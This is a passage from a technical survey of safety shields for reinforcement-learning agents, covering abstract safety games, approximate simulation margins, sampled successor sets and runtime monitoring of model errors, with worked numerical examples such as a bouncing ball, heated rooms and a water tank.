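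A loose bound can leave the abstract game without a solution. When Reissig and colleagues replaced L(u) with a single matrix covering the worst case over all inputs, the number of transitions rose by only 16%, to 43,288,873. The abstraction was still sound, but the controller could no longer win the game. If an abstract game has no solution, a tighter bound is worth trying before concluding that the real system is uncontrollable.

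In their second example, an airliner's landing, the thrust can deviate by 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by a quarter of a degree. Both deviations enter the growth bound through w. Enlarged cells allow for measurement errors. With 210 cells in each of three dimensions and 20 inputs, the game has about 9.38 billion transitions, or roughly 50 for each cell and input. Building it took 674 seconds and solving it took 26. The task in these examples is to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, but a safety shield needs the same successor sets.

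### Changing the coordinates before gridding

A grid of rectangles works badly when the system moves diagonally or in circles. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles a round obstacle at the origin. A point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it. But on a four-by-four grid of square cells, the iteration eventually removes all sixteen cells, because each contains some state that leads to a cell already marked unsafe.

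The same problem is easy in polar coordinates, which describe a position by its angle and its distance from the origin. The distance never changes as the point circles, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to one that overlaps it. The iteration therefore removes no cells after the initial marking.

To build a game in new coordinates, the engineer defines a function f from the old state space to the new one and lays the grid over the new space. To find a cell's successors, the engineer takes all the original states that f maps into the cell, applies the real successor map to them, and converts the results with f. Every cell that overlaps the converted set is a successor. While the system runs, the shield converts the current state with f and looks up its cell. The learning agent can keep using the original coordinates.

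A good choice of f often includes a quantity that stays constant while the system moves freely, such as the distance from the origin or the energy of a falling ball. Brorholt and colleagues compared the original and transformed grids for three systems, choosing grid sizes that gave shields of similar shape:

| System | New coordinates | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | Time, original | Time, transformed |
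|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The software behind these figures estimates successor sets by sampling, so the times don't include the time needed to compute a guaranteed bound. The transformed shield also helped the satellite agent, which earned rewards by visiting target areas. The agent, trained in the original coordinates, scored 1.499 with the transformed shield, 1.123 with no shield and 0.786 with the original shield. The original grid marks a wide zone around the central obstacle as unsafe, although the satellite could safely fly straight ahead there.

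For the pole, the researchers knew of no useful constant quantity, so they derived the new coordinate from a rough calculation. On a grid of 20 × 20 cells in the original coordinates, the full iteration removes every cell. They stopped it after three rounds, when the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions was visible, and fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the remaining region. The new coordinate is the angular velocity minus the value of this curve. A shield from the unfinished iteration would guarantee just three safe steps, but they used the iteration only to choose the coordinates. A poor guess can make the final shield too restrictive, but not unsafe, because the final game has its own proof.

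The transformation must respect step 2. Brorholt and colleagues state their soundness theorem for any f, but in their formula, a cell is safe if it lies inside f(K1), the converted safe set. This test can fail if f sends a safe state and an unsafe one to the same point. Suppose a road has a wall 2 metres to the left of its centre line and nothing on the right, and f keeps only the distance from the centre line. A car 3 metres to the right is safe, so a distance of 3 metres is in f(K1). But the cell containing that distance also covers the position 3 metres to the left, which is behind the wall. The correct test is whether every original state that f sends into the cell is safe.

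If f is one-to-one, as it is for all three systems in the table, the two tests are equivalent. Brorholt and colleagues recommend one-to-one functions for a different reason, which is that merging states makes the successor sets less precise. For example, when they described the ball by its energy and height instead of its energy and velocity, the model could not distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, and every cell became unsafe.

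### Leaving out parts of the state

The tank model omits the water temperature, although the tank has a heater and the agent's task is to save energy. This is harmless because temperature doesn't affect the water level, except perhaps by changing how much hot water people use, and the model already allows every outflow from 0 to 1 litre per second.

Dropping such features is an explicit step in the workflow that Pranger and Könighofer describe for Tempestpy, their software library for shielding. The user models only the features relevant to the safety requirement. If the model contains probabilities, the user can replace them with choices by an adversary to get a worst-case guarantee. For its own grid worlds, Tempestpy generates the model from the environment's definition. For any other system, the user has to judge which features are relevant, and the paper gives no test for this.

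A feature can matter even if the safety requirement doesn't mention it. The requirement for a delivery drone might refer only to the drone's position and the buildings, but the weight of its parcel also matters if the wind pushes a lightly loaded drone further. A model based on heavy parcels will then lack some of the lightly loaded drone's real successor states. An adversary doesn't fix this, because it can choose only among outcomes that the model contains.

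To find the relevant variables, the engineer starts with those in the safety requirement, adds every variable that affects how the listed ones change or which inputs are enabled, and repeats this until the list stops growing. Model-checking researchers call the result the cone of influence. The variables outside it don't affect safety, so the engineer can drop them.

For the pole on the cart, the safety requirement limits only the pole's angle. The angular velocity determines how the angle changes, and its own change depends on the angle, the angular velocity and the force on the cart. The cart's position and speed don't appear in these equations, so Brorholt and colleagues drop both and solve a two-dimensional game instead of a four-dimensional one. On a real track with a buffer at each end, hitting a buffer would jolt the pole, so the model would have to include the cart's position.

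The list of variables often grows until it covers almost everything. Meyer and colleagues consider a circular building in which each room exchanges heat with its two neighbours, so the list for one room eventually includes every other room. The engineer can still omit variables, but has to treat their influence as a move of the environment. To find the successors for one room, Meyer and colleagues let all temperatures outside that room's model vary over their entire safe intervals, and all other heaters over their entire range of settings. They then do the same for every other room and combine the controllers. They can assume that the other rooms stay within their safe intervals because each room has a controller that keeps it there. For a variable that nobody controls, the engineer would have to include every value it can take.

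The stronger the influence of the omitted components, the more this restricts the controller. In a building with 20 rooms, every temperature has to stay between 19 and 21 °C, and each room's next temperature includes 0.45 times that of each neighbour. If a room's model omits both neighbours, their possible temperatures alone spread the result over 1.8 degrees of the 2-degree safe interval. A heater setting of about 0.35 would just keep the room within that interval, but it is not one of the five available settings, which are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.6. The resulting controller therefore allows no setting in any state. When each room's model includes the temperatures of both neighbours, the combined controller covers the entire safe set, and computing it takes 3 seconds.

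A smaller building with four rooms and different temperature limits allows a comparison with the full model. At the finest resolution tested, the results were:

| Temperatures in each room's model | Cells with a safe action, out of 160,000 | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| All four rooms, in a single model | 145,180 | 18,339 s |
| The room and its two neighbours | 143,480 | 3.84 s |
| Only the room itself | 0 | 0.44 s |

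Including the neighbours therefore preserved almost 99% of the full model's safe cells and reduced the time from five hours to four seconds.

All three models in the table are sound, including the useless one. An unsound model can look much better. Suppose an engineer simplifies the 20-room building by fixing both of a room's neighbours at a typical 20 °C. If the room is also at 20 °C, every heater setting then appears safe, because the next temperature would be between 19.1 and 20.7 °C. But if both neighbours are really at 19 °C and the shield lets the agent turn the heater off, the room cools to 18.2 °C.

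## Allowing a bounded error between model and system

A model can be slightly wrong and still support a safe shield, provided the engineer can prove a limit on the error. Approximate alternating simulation includes this limit in the relation. Let H1 and H2 be output maps that give the quantities in the safety requirement, such as the gap to the car in front. R is an ε-approximate alternating simulation if it matches moves as an alternating simulation does and if, for every pair (x1, x2) in R, the distance between H1(x1) and H2(x2) is at most ε. This bound replaces the rule that related states must carry the same labels, but it doesn't allow for missing moves. If ice can carry the real car five metres further than any abstract successor, ε must be at least five metres.

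Pola and Tabuada introduced a two-way version of this relation to control theory. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) also defines the one-way version, which is enough to prove a shield safe.

### The safety margin

The error affects the obligation on safe labels, which requires that a safe abstract state represent only safe concrete states. To meet this obligation, the engineer shrinks the safe set by ε, so an abstract state counts as safe only if every output within ε of its own output is safe. The rest of the safety proof is unchanged.

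Suppose a car must stay at least 2.0 metres behind the car in front, and ε is 0.3 metres. The shield then enforces a gap of at least 2.3 metres in the abstract game, which ensures that the real gap is at least 2.0 metres.

Suppose the engineer omits the margin and solves the game for 2.0 metres. The real gap is 2.2 metres, and the shield looks up a related abstract state with a gap of 2.5 metres. The agent proposes an input that closes the gap by 0.4 metres. In the model the gap falls to 2.1 metres, from which the controller can hold its distance, so the shield allows the input. The real gap falls to 1.8 metres, which violates the requirement even though the model matched the move correctly and the error never exceeded 0.3 metres. With the margin, the abstract gap of 2.1 metres would have counted as unsafe and the shield would have blocked the input.

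The margin has to cover the error in every quantity in the requirement. If the car must stay two seconds behind, the required gap in metres is twice the speed in metres per second. An error of 0.1 metres per second in the speed adds 0.2 metres to the margin, bringing it to 0.5 metres.

*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* proves that the shrunken game gives a safe controller, and bounds how restrictive the margin can make it. If the relation works in both directions, the resulting shield allows at least everything that an ideal shield for a safe set shrunk by 2ε would allow. In the example, it is no stricter than an ideal shield for a gap of 2.6 metres. The engineer can also solve the abstract game for a safe set expanded by ε, here a gap of 1.7 metres. The result is not a safe shield, but it allows everything that the ideal shield for 2.0 metres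 allows. If an input is missing from the first table but present in the second, the approximation may be blocking it needlessly.

The same paper applies this to a power converter whose two state variables must stay in a square of side 0.5. With ε = 0.05, the square shrinks to a side of 0.4 and loses 36% of its area. The iteration finishes in two rounds for the shrunken game, which has 169,744 safe states, and in four rounds for the expanded game, which has 383,161. *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) uses the same shrunken safe set for a controller that reads only rounded states.

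### Errors that stay bounded and errors that grow

A fixed margin protects the system forever only if the error never exceeds that margin. Each step of the model usually adds a new error, because the model rounds the next state to a grid point. How the old error changes depends on the system.

Suppose rounding adds up to 5 centimetres of error per step and the error starts at zero. If the system halves the existing error at each step, the error never reaches 10 centimetres. If the system leaves the existing error unchanged, the error can reach 30 centimetres after six steps and exceed the margin on the seventh. If the system doubles the existing error, the error can reach 5, 15 and then 35 centimetres, exceeding the margin on the third step.

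If the controller sets the speed directly, the gap between two cars belongs to the middle case, because two gaps that start 10 centimetres apart stay 10 centimetres apart under the same inputs. Measuring the real gap again at each step does not solve the problem. The shield can always find a grid point near the new gap, but that point may not be among the successors the game checked, so it may lie outside the winning region.

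Incremental stability keeps the error bounded. A system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories approach each other under the same inputs and disturbances, wherever they start. Formally, the distance between them after time t is at most β(d, t), where d is the initial distance and β falls to zero as t grows. Ordinary stability only requires trajectories to approach one particular state.

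Pola and Tabuada give a numerical check for their three-state model, in which differences shrink by a factor of e⁻² in each sampling period:

> e⁻² ε + μ + η/2 ≤ ε

The error from simplifying the inputs is μ = 0.01, and the grid spacing is η = 1, so rounding adds at most 0.5. With ε = 0.6, the old error shrinks to 0.081 and the new total is 0.591. Since this is below 0.6, the same argument applies at every later step. The same model failed earlier against disturbances, so the alternation of moves is still needed even when the error is bounded.

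The inequality also shows that a smaller ε requires a finer grid, and therefore a larger game. A system whose trajectories converge slowly also requires a finer grid. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that every incrementally stable system without disturbances has a model of any desired precision, and that the model is finite if the state space is bounded. Pola and Tabuada extend the existence result to systems with disturbances, though their model may have infinitely many states.

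They also show that the two-way relation can fail without stability. In a system whose state grows at a rate equal to its own value, the difference between two states grows by a factor of e per unit of time. Two states 1 centimetre apart are therefore about 1.5 metres apart after five time units. The relation then fails because no single abstract state can be within 0.3 metres of both.

A shield needs the relation in only one direction, and Zamani and colleagues establish that direction without requiring stability. From an abstract state, their model computes where the system would end up and adds every grid point within a certain distance as a successor that the environment can choose. That distance includes the largest size an error of ε could grow to in one step, so the real state is always within ε of some abstract successor.

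The environment is stronger in the unstable system's model because each input has more possible successors. With ε = 0.3, a grid spacing of 0.1 and a time step of 1, and ignoring the error from simplifying the inputs, the distance for the unstable system is 0.3e + 0.1, or about 0.92, so each input has 18 or 19 successors. If differences shrink by a factor of e² instead, the distance is about 0.14 and each input has only two or three. The unstable system's model is still sound, but the controller has to win from every successor, which may be impossible.

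When the system has random noise, the error may need a different kind of bound. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected error, or the expected value of one of its powers. The error in a single run can exceed its average, so this kind of bound belongs with the probabilistic guarantees in a later section.

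### When the model moves too abruptly

Even a stable system can drift away from its model if the abstract controller can make instant changes that the real one can make only gradually. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle with a position and a velocity, whose controller sets the acceleration within limits. The model keeps only the position and lets the controller set the velocity. The abstract vehicle can therefore reverse instantly, while the real one has to slow down first. Alternating simulation requires a match for every abstract input, including such reversals, so it holds only with a large error bound ε.

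Their general relation is more lenient. It relates triples (x1, x2, u2), which include the current abstract input u2, and it requires a match for at least one future course of that input instead of all of them. For linear systems without disturbances, they construct a low-level feedback rule that makes the real vehicle follow the abstract one. Their main theorem assumes that the abstract input changes continuously and at a limited rate. In one test, the abstract velocity rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 50 time units. The new rule kept the real and abstract positions within 0.5 of each other, but an earlier rule did not.

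Huang and colleagues prove that the outputs of the model and the system stay close, but they do not state a separate safety theorem. For a fixed abstract controller that respects the limits, safety follows if the engineer shrinks the safe set by ε. Safety also holds between checks because the relation holds in continuous time.

A permissive shield needs a stronger guarantee, because the agent may choose any allowed input and the relation ensures a match for only some. Abrupt switching is a particular problem. A corollary permits jumps in the abstract input up to a certain size, but its formula omits the error left over from earlier jumps, so two permitted jumps in quick succession can push the error above ε. A safer design adds the abstract velocity to the game's state and lets the controller choose only how fast that velocity changes, within the theorem's limits. Every enabled input then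 has a match. For this simple vehicle, however, the abstract model would have as many variables as the real system, so it would no longer be a simplification.

### Ordering instead of closeness

A margin of ε limits errors equally in both directions, although often only one direction is dangerous. If the model always underestimates the gap to the car in front, a large error may make the shield cautious but cannot cause a violation. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define a relation that requires H1(x1) ≤ H2(x2) + ε, so the real output may be far below the abstract one but at most ε above it.

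The method is for monotone systems such as the water tank, where a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. To build the model, the engineer represents each cell by its upper corner and follows only that corner under the largest disturbance. With the valve open, cell k then needs only one successor, k+2, which is the highest of the three it had in the earlier game. The construction achieves ε = 0, so the safe set does not have to shrink.

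The condition on inputs is stricter than in alternating simulation. If the abstract controller may use an input, every smaller real input must also work. Saoud and colleagues chose this condition to give the real controller more freedom, which is useful for a shield. Under this condition, a shield that permits one heater setting also permits all lower ones.

The safety guarantee covers only one-sided limits. The specification must be lower-closed, meaning that if a run is acceptable, any run that is lower at every step is acceptable too. "The tank must not overflow" is one example. A mirrored version of the method can handle "the tank must not run dry" or a minimum gap between cars. The tank's full requirement has both limits, so neither version covers it alone. An engineer could build one shield for each limit, but in some states the two might have no allowed action in common.

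A second model represents each cell by its lower corner, which makes the game easier for the controller. If the controller loses even this game, no controller can win on the real system. If it wins this game but loses the first, a winning controller may or may not exist, and the engineer needs a finer grid. The paper gives a formula for how fine. With one-litre cells, losing the first game proves that no controller could keep the tank one litre below its limit if an extra disturbance of up to one litre could occur at each step.

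Engineers can also build both models from measurements, without equations. Suppose the tank once rose from 95 to 97 litres with the valve open, the largest inflow and no outflow. By monotonicity, the level can never rise above 97 in one step from any level up to 95, whatever the valve does. Each measurement therefore limits many cells, and where no measurement applies, the model assumes the worst case. The resulting guarantee is certain rather than statistical, provided the engineer knows that the system is monotone and that each measurement was taken under the largest disturbance. If the disturbances varied, the engineer needs a bound on how strongly they affect the next state, and adds the largest possible effect to each measurement.

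### A margin that varies from place to place

A robot needs a precise model near a wall but not in the middle of an empty hall. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) lets the error bound ε depend on the state. In one example, the state is a number between 1 and 16 that doubles at each step. The model may be off by up to 0.5 near 1 and up to 3 near 13. A uniform bound would have to be 0.5 everywhere, which requires 32 abstract states, whereas the varying bound requires 8.

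Incremental stability is not strictly necessary for a bounded error. The doubling system lacks it, but on the range from 1 to 16 the error stays bounded because the number soon leaves the range and errors have little time to grow. If the range has no upper end, no uniform bound works, but a bound of a third of the abstract value does. For general systems, Coppola and colleagues prove that a suitable model exists if the distance between two trajectories stays below a limit that depends only on their initial distance, which is a weaker condition than incremental stability. The system must also either settle at a stable equilibrium or leave the modelled region within a fixed number of steps. The second option is of little use for a shield, which must keep the system in a safe region forever.

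The results do not yet apply to shields. The systems in the paper have neither control inputs nor disturbances, so the relation does not separate the controller's moves from the environment's. An engineer could use the relation to check a finished controller in a predictable environment, with a margin at each abstract state equal to the local ε. A shield would need an alternating version of the relation. Coppola and colleagues plan to extend the method to models where a state can have several possible successors, which would be a step towards that version.

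## What happens when environment moves are missing

Even an approximate relation has to match every real move. Engineers often estimate the successor sets from simulations or recorded data, and an outcome that never occurred in those runs is missing from F2, so the obligation on environment moves fails. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains why it is hard to build a sound model from data alone. Engineers usually derive growth bounds from the system's partial derivatives, which they can't calculate without its equations.

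Even when the equations are known, the exact calculation can be too slow or impossible. The main example in the 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds, the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when it is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce off the ground removes 3% to 15% of its speed. The ball counts as dead if it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less. An algorithm can decide exactly which cells of height and velocity lead to which, but the time it needs may grow doubly exponentially.

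### Successor sets from simulations

Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the successors of each cell and input by simulation:

1. Place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell. With n = 4, a cell of the ball's two-dimensional state space contains 16 points.
2. Apply the input at each point and simulate the system for one control period.
3. Note the cell in which each simulation ends.
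4. Use these cells as the successor set, and solve the safety game as usual.

If the outcome is partly random, the program can treat the random quantity as another dimension and place points along it too. Alternatively, it can use only the worst value, which for the ball is the greatest loss of speed at a bounce. This leaves out the milder outcomes, so the engineer has to know that they are never more dangerous for the controller than the worst one.

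The paper's safety theorem states that a strategy safe in the game is also safe on the real system. The theorem assumes exact successor sets, which make the relation between states and cells an alternating simulation.

As Brorholt and colleagues point out, the theorem does not apply to sampled sets. If the simulator is accurate, every cell the program records is a real successor, but the program may miss others. The sampled game therefore under-approximates the environment, whereas a sound model must over-approximate it. Each missing successor removes one of the environment's options, so the winning region can only stay the same or grow. This means a shield built from the sampled game can be too permissive, but never stricter than one built from the exact game on the same grid.

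### The bouncing-ball experiment

The researchers measured how many successors the method misses by drawing 10⁸ random states, applying a random input to each and checking whether the model contained the resulting transition. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, the model contained it more than 99% of the time. Extra points improved accuracy more than smaller cells did. But a run lasts 120 seconds and contains 1,200 decisions, so at an error rate of 1%, each run would include about 12 moves missing from the model.

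They then tested each finished shield for a million episodes with an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions. They preferred a random agent because a trained one might have learned to play safely and so would rarely test the shield. For comparison, they built shields with JuliaReach, a program that computes guaranteed over-approximations of the reachable states. It divides each control period into short time steps, and shorter steps give tighter bounds.

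| Cell size | Successor sets from | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 samples per dimension | 11 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 samples per dimension | 17 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run |
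| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state rejected |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

At the smaller cell size, sampling with four points per dimension was about 130 times faster than the guaranteed method. The two shields largely agreed, but the guaranteed one was slightly more cautious. With the coarser time step, JuliaReach's bounds were so loose that the controller lost the game from the initial state. With cells of size 0.02, JuliaReach could not show that any safe strategy existed. The ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach because its equations of motion are linear.

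For each sampled shield that had no unsafe runs, the paper reports a 99% confidence interval of 99.9999% to 100% for the probability of a safe run. The standard calculation for a million runs without a failure gives a lower limit of 99.9995%, the figure the paper reports for its other systems. A lower limit of 99.9999% would require about five million runs.

### What a million clean runs establish

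The interval applies to the random agent in simulated two-minute runs from the usual starting heights. An unsafe run is very unlikely for that agent, but a shield is supposed to work for any agent, and another agent may visit different states.

Suppose an accident requires 40 particular choices in a row, and the shield allows both actions each time. A random agent has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of making those 40 choices from a given starting point. The sequence could begin at more than a thousand points in a run, so it would occur in about one run in a billion. A million test runs would almost certainly not include it. But if those 40 choices earn a high reward, a trained agent may make them in every run.

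Trained agents also have a reason to approach the limits of what the shield allows. In the cruise-control task, the agent gets the most reward by following the other car as closely as possible, so it spends much of its time where a missing successor is most dangerous. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes a related failure, "model exploitation", in which an agent trained on an imperfect model finds behaviour that does well in the model and badly in reality. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a reinforcement-learning algorithm will inevitably find and exploit even tiny inaccuracies in its simulator. If the engineer samples the shield's successors from the agent's training simulator, the shield and the agent share the simulator's errors.

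*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommends adversarial testing, which deliberately searches for failures. An engineer could test a shield this way by training an agent to reach unsafe states while the shield is active. This agent would test the shield much harder than a random one would, but in a simulator it can find only failures the simulator can produce.

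Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons why their shields are nevertheless safe in practice. More samples can make the successor sets accurate, and because the transitions connect whole cells, the abstraction often tolerates small errors.

Missing an environment move can be harmless, as in the hot-water tank. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres per second. If a program simulates only these two extremes, from the bottom and the top of cell k, every simulation ends in cell k or k+2, and the program misses k+1. The shield is still correct, because in this game k+1 is winning whenever k and k+2 both are. The same error can be unsafe for a robot that moves between 0 and 2 metres along a corridor with a narrow pit in the middle. Simulations of the two extremes can end on opposite sides of the pit, and the shield then allows a move that may end in the pit.

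In the same paper, a result for a circuit that raises DC voltage supports the claim of tolerance but also shows a weakness of the test. With cells of size 0.05 and two samples per dimension, the method produced a shield that passed all its test runs. With three or four samples, the controller lost the game from the initial state. The extra samples must have added real successors that were outside the first game's winning region and reachable under inputs the first shield allowed. The first shield therefore depended on missing moves, and the test runs did not reveal this dependence.

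### What Uppaal Coshy guarantees and what it estimates

Uppaal Coshy, a 2025 tool, automates this method for a wide range of models. The theorem in *Uppaal Coshy* again assumes that the safe cells and successors are exact, but the tool estimates both.

The tool counts a cell as safe if all its sample points are safe, so the obligation on safe labels may also fail. The check is exact if the model has a separate discrete state for the accident, such as "Stop" for the dead ball, because each cell then lies entirely inside or entirely outside that state.

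The tool draws the random quantities from their distribution and repeats each simulation m times, whereas the 2023 method places points systematically along them. Random sampling works for any distribution, but the developers warn that it may miss "some corner-case behavior". For one model with two dimensions, they used 16 points per cell and m = 20, which makes 320 simulations for each cell and input. If an outcome has a probability of 1% at every point, all 320 simulations miss it in about 4% of cells, and this rises to about 73% if the probability is 0.1%.

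Two user settings can also make a shield unsafe. The first determines what happens when a simulation leaves the grid. By default, the tool reports an error, but the user can choose to treat everything outside the grid as safe or as unsafe, or have the tool classify it by sampling there. Treating it as safe is another case of counting unmodelled behaviour as a win. The second setting determines which variables the grid includes. The tool fixes every omitted variable at its initial value instead of letting the environment vary it. This is harmless for a clock that always reads zero when the controller acts, but not for the condition of a road, which can change during a run.

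The tool also compresses the finished shield into a decision tree, which reduced the ball's table from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

When the developers tested the ball's shield, a trained agent that had learned only to save effort let the ball die in all 10,000 runs without the shield. With the shield, none of 10,000 runs was unsafe, so with 99% confidence the probability of an unsafe run is at most 0.053%. For four models together, the paper states only that the shields are at least 99.47% safe. This looks like a misprint for 99.947%, since those tests also had 10,000 runs without a failure.

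### Putting a number on the missing moves

Statistics can limit the total probability of the moves that sampling has missed. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, draw N states uniformly at random from the whole state space and note the transition each one makes between cells. They then count the transitions that occurred exactly once. If there are many, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. Let c be this count and M the total probability of all transitions not yet seen. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ,

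> M ≤ c/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N).

In their example, a vehicle moves on a grid of 1,000 cells. In 10,000 samples, 12 transitions appear only once, so M is at most 0.0935 with 95% confidence. They conclude that the model contains every transition with a probability of at least 10%.

That conclusion is true but of little use for this grid. The cells are equally large, so a random state falls in any particular cell only 0.1% of the time, and no transition out of that cell can have a higher probability. The guarantee therefore covers none of the transitions. According to the same formula, covering transitions with a probability of 0.1% takes at least 85 million samples. The vehicle also follows a fixed controller, whereas a shield's game needs successor sets for every input. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the data whether a missing transition is impossible or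 merely rare.

Other researchers include the uncertainty in the relation itself. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) defines an alternating simulation in which the model matches a real transition with probability at least 1 − μ. With confidence 1 − δ, this bound holds for all abstract transitions at once, and the relation becomes the usual approximate one as μ and δ approach zero. The chance of an unmatched move grows with the length of the run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unmatched, independently of the others, a run of 1,200 steps has a 70% chance of at least one unmatched move. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024) accordingly limits its version of the relation to a fixed number of steps and to starting states drawn at random. A shield that has to keep a system safe forever has no guarantee after those steps.

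### Learning the model during training

Some shields start without a model and learn one from the agent's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds a finite automaton from everything the agent has done and observed. The automaton starts as a tree with one branch for each history. The program merges two nodes of the tree if their recorded futures don't conflict, so the shield can block an action that led to a crash after a similar history. With little data, almost any two nodes seem compatible, so the program also requires them to share a sufficiently long stretch of recorded future. As training continues, the program regularly updates the automaton and solves the safety game again.

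At first, most moves are missing from the automaton. If the shield blocked everything untried, the agent could not learn, so the game sends unknown moves to an extra state that counts as safe. The shield can therefore prevent an accident from happening again, and sometimes prevent a similar one, but it usually can't prevent the first accident of its kind.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned automaton contains every sequence of moves the real system can make, with the same observations. They argue that the automaton eventually meets this condition for the actions the shield allows, provided the agent tries all of them and the episodes are long enough. Until then, the agent is acting on the real system with a shield that has no safety guarantee.

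The researchers tested the method on seven tasks and trained 30 agents per task. In each task, agents trained with their shield had fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than agents trained with no shield or with an earlier method that also learns its model. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77% compared with no shield. In a task with two robots on a small grid, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. They had first removed any randomness that the shield could not observe, because the automaton allows only one outcome once both players have moved.

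*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes a similar loop in which the program relearns a probabilistic model from the agent's records at each iteration. It too is meant to reduce the number of violations during exploration, not to rule them out.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of missing moves by assuming that the engineer knows every possible transition and has to learn only the probabilities. They found that a cautious early shield can block the exploration that would show an action to be harmless. Their agent therefore picks at random from all actions in 5% of steps, including actions the shield would block.

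In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write the assumptions about the environment as explicit logical rules. While the system runs, a program checks whether the environment obeys them. If it doesn't, the program pauses the agent, weakens the violated assumption and computes a new shield. If no shield can meet the requirements under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the requirements too.

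One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high but must be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original rules assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no controller can meet both requirements, so the repair has to relax at least one of them. The new shield is then correct for a weaker standard of safety. Someone responsible for the mine should therefore decide in advance which requirement may be relaxed.

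*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reviews methods that learn or adapt the model and concludes that they can provide provable safety if there are formal guarantees on the model's accuracy.

### Noticing a move the model lacks

An engineer can compare the real system with the abstract game at every step:

1. Before each action, store the abstract state x2 and the input u that the system will carry out. If the shield replaced the agent's choice, u is the replacement.
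2. After the action, find the new abstract state x2′.
3. If x2′ is not in F2(x2,u), record the event with as much detail about the concrete states as the sensors provide, and raise an alarm.

The program should also raise an alarm if the system cannot carry out an input that the model enables, because this violates the obligation on controller moves. If cells overlap, the new state may lie in several of them. For alternating simulation, the program should then raise an alarm only if none of these cells is in F2(x2,u). For a feedback refinement relation, it should raise one if any of them is missing from F2(x2,u).

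The comparison requires the model's full list of transitions, while the shield needs only the allowed inputs. A simpler monitor could check only whether the new state is still in the winning region, but it would miss unmodelled moves that end inside that region. Those moves are useful warnings because they reveal an error in the model before it causes an accident.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives monitors from a verified model and proves that future behaviour is safe as long as the monitor's conditions hold. It also points out that a physical system, unlike a purely digital one, cannot go back and try something else. If the environment makes a move that is missing from the model, the monitor detects it only after it has happened.

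In the dry-road model of the winter car, F2(fast, brake) = {slow} and the winning region is {stopped, slow, fast}. Suppose the car brakes at high speed and skids. The monitor records the transition from fast to skidding, and the engineer adds it to the model. Extra successors can only shrink the winning region, so the iteration can start from the old region instead of the whole safe set. One round removes "fast" and leaves {stopped, slow}. The new shield will prevent the next skid, but the car is already outside the winning region, so the system also needs an emergency response that does not depend on the game.

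Adding only the observed transition is rarely enough. The skid shows that the model leaves out ice, which can affect braking in many other cells. The engineer has to find the cause and recompute every successor set it affects, for example with a larger bound on the disturbance.

A single recorded event that is missing from the abstract game voids the guarantee, because the safety proof requires a match at every step and covers nothing after an unmatched one. If the event happened under an input that the shield allowed, the engineer can't dismiss it as an error in an unused part of the model. If the new state is still in the winning region, the direct test on the shield's set of states may still succeed, but the engineer has to run it with corrected successor sets.

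The absence of such events proves much less. At ten decisions per second, the ball's controller takes almost 28 hours to make a million moves. If the monitor has found nothing in that time, and later moves resemble the earlier ones, the engineer can be 99% confident that there are fewer than 4.6 unmodelled moves per million. That still allows one about every six hours. A million moves are also too few to try both inputs in each of the 900,000 cells of the coarser grid. The agent may visit new cells as it learns, and the environment can change. For example, a car's log from the summer contains no skids on ice, so checking it won't reveal whether the model omits them.

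## Shields that bound the probability of harm

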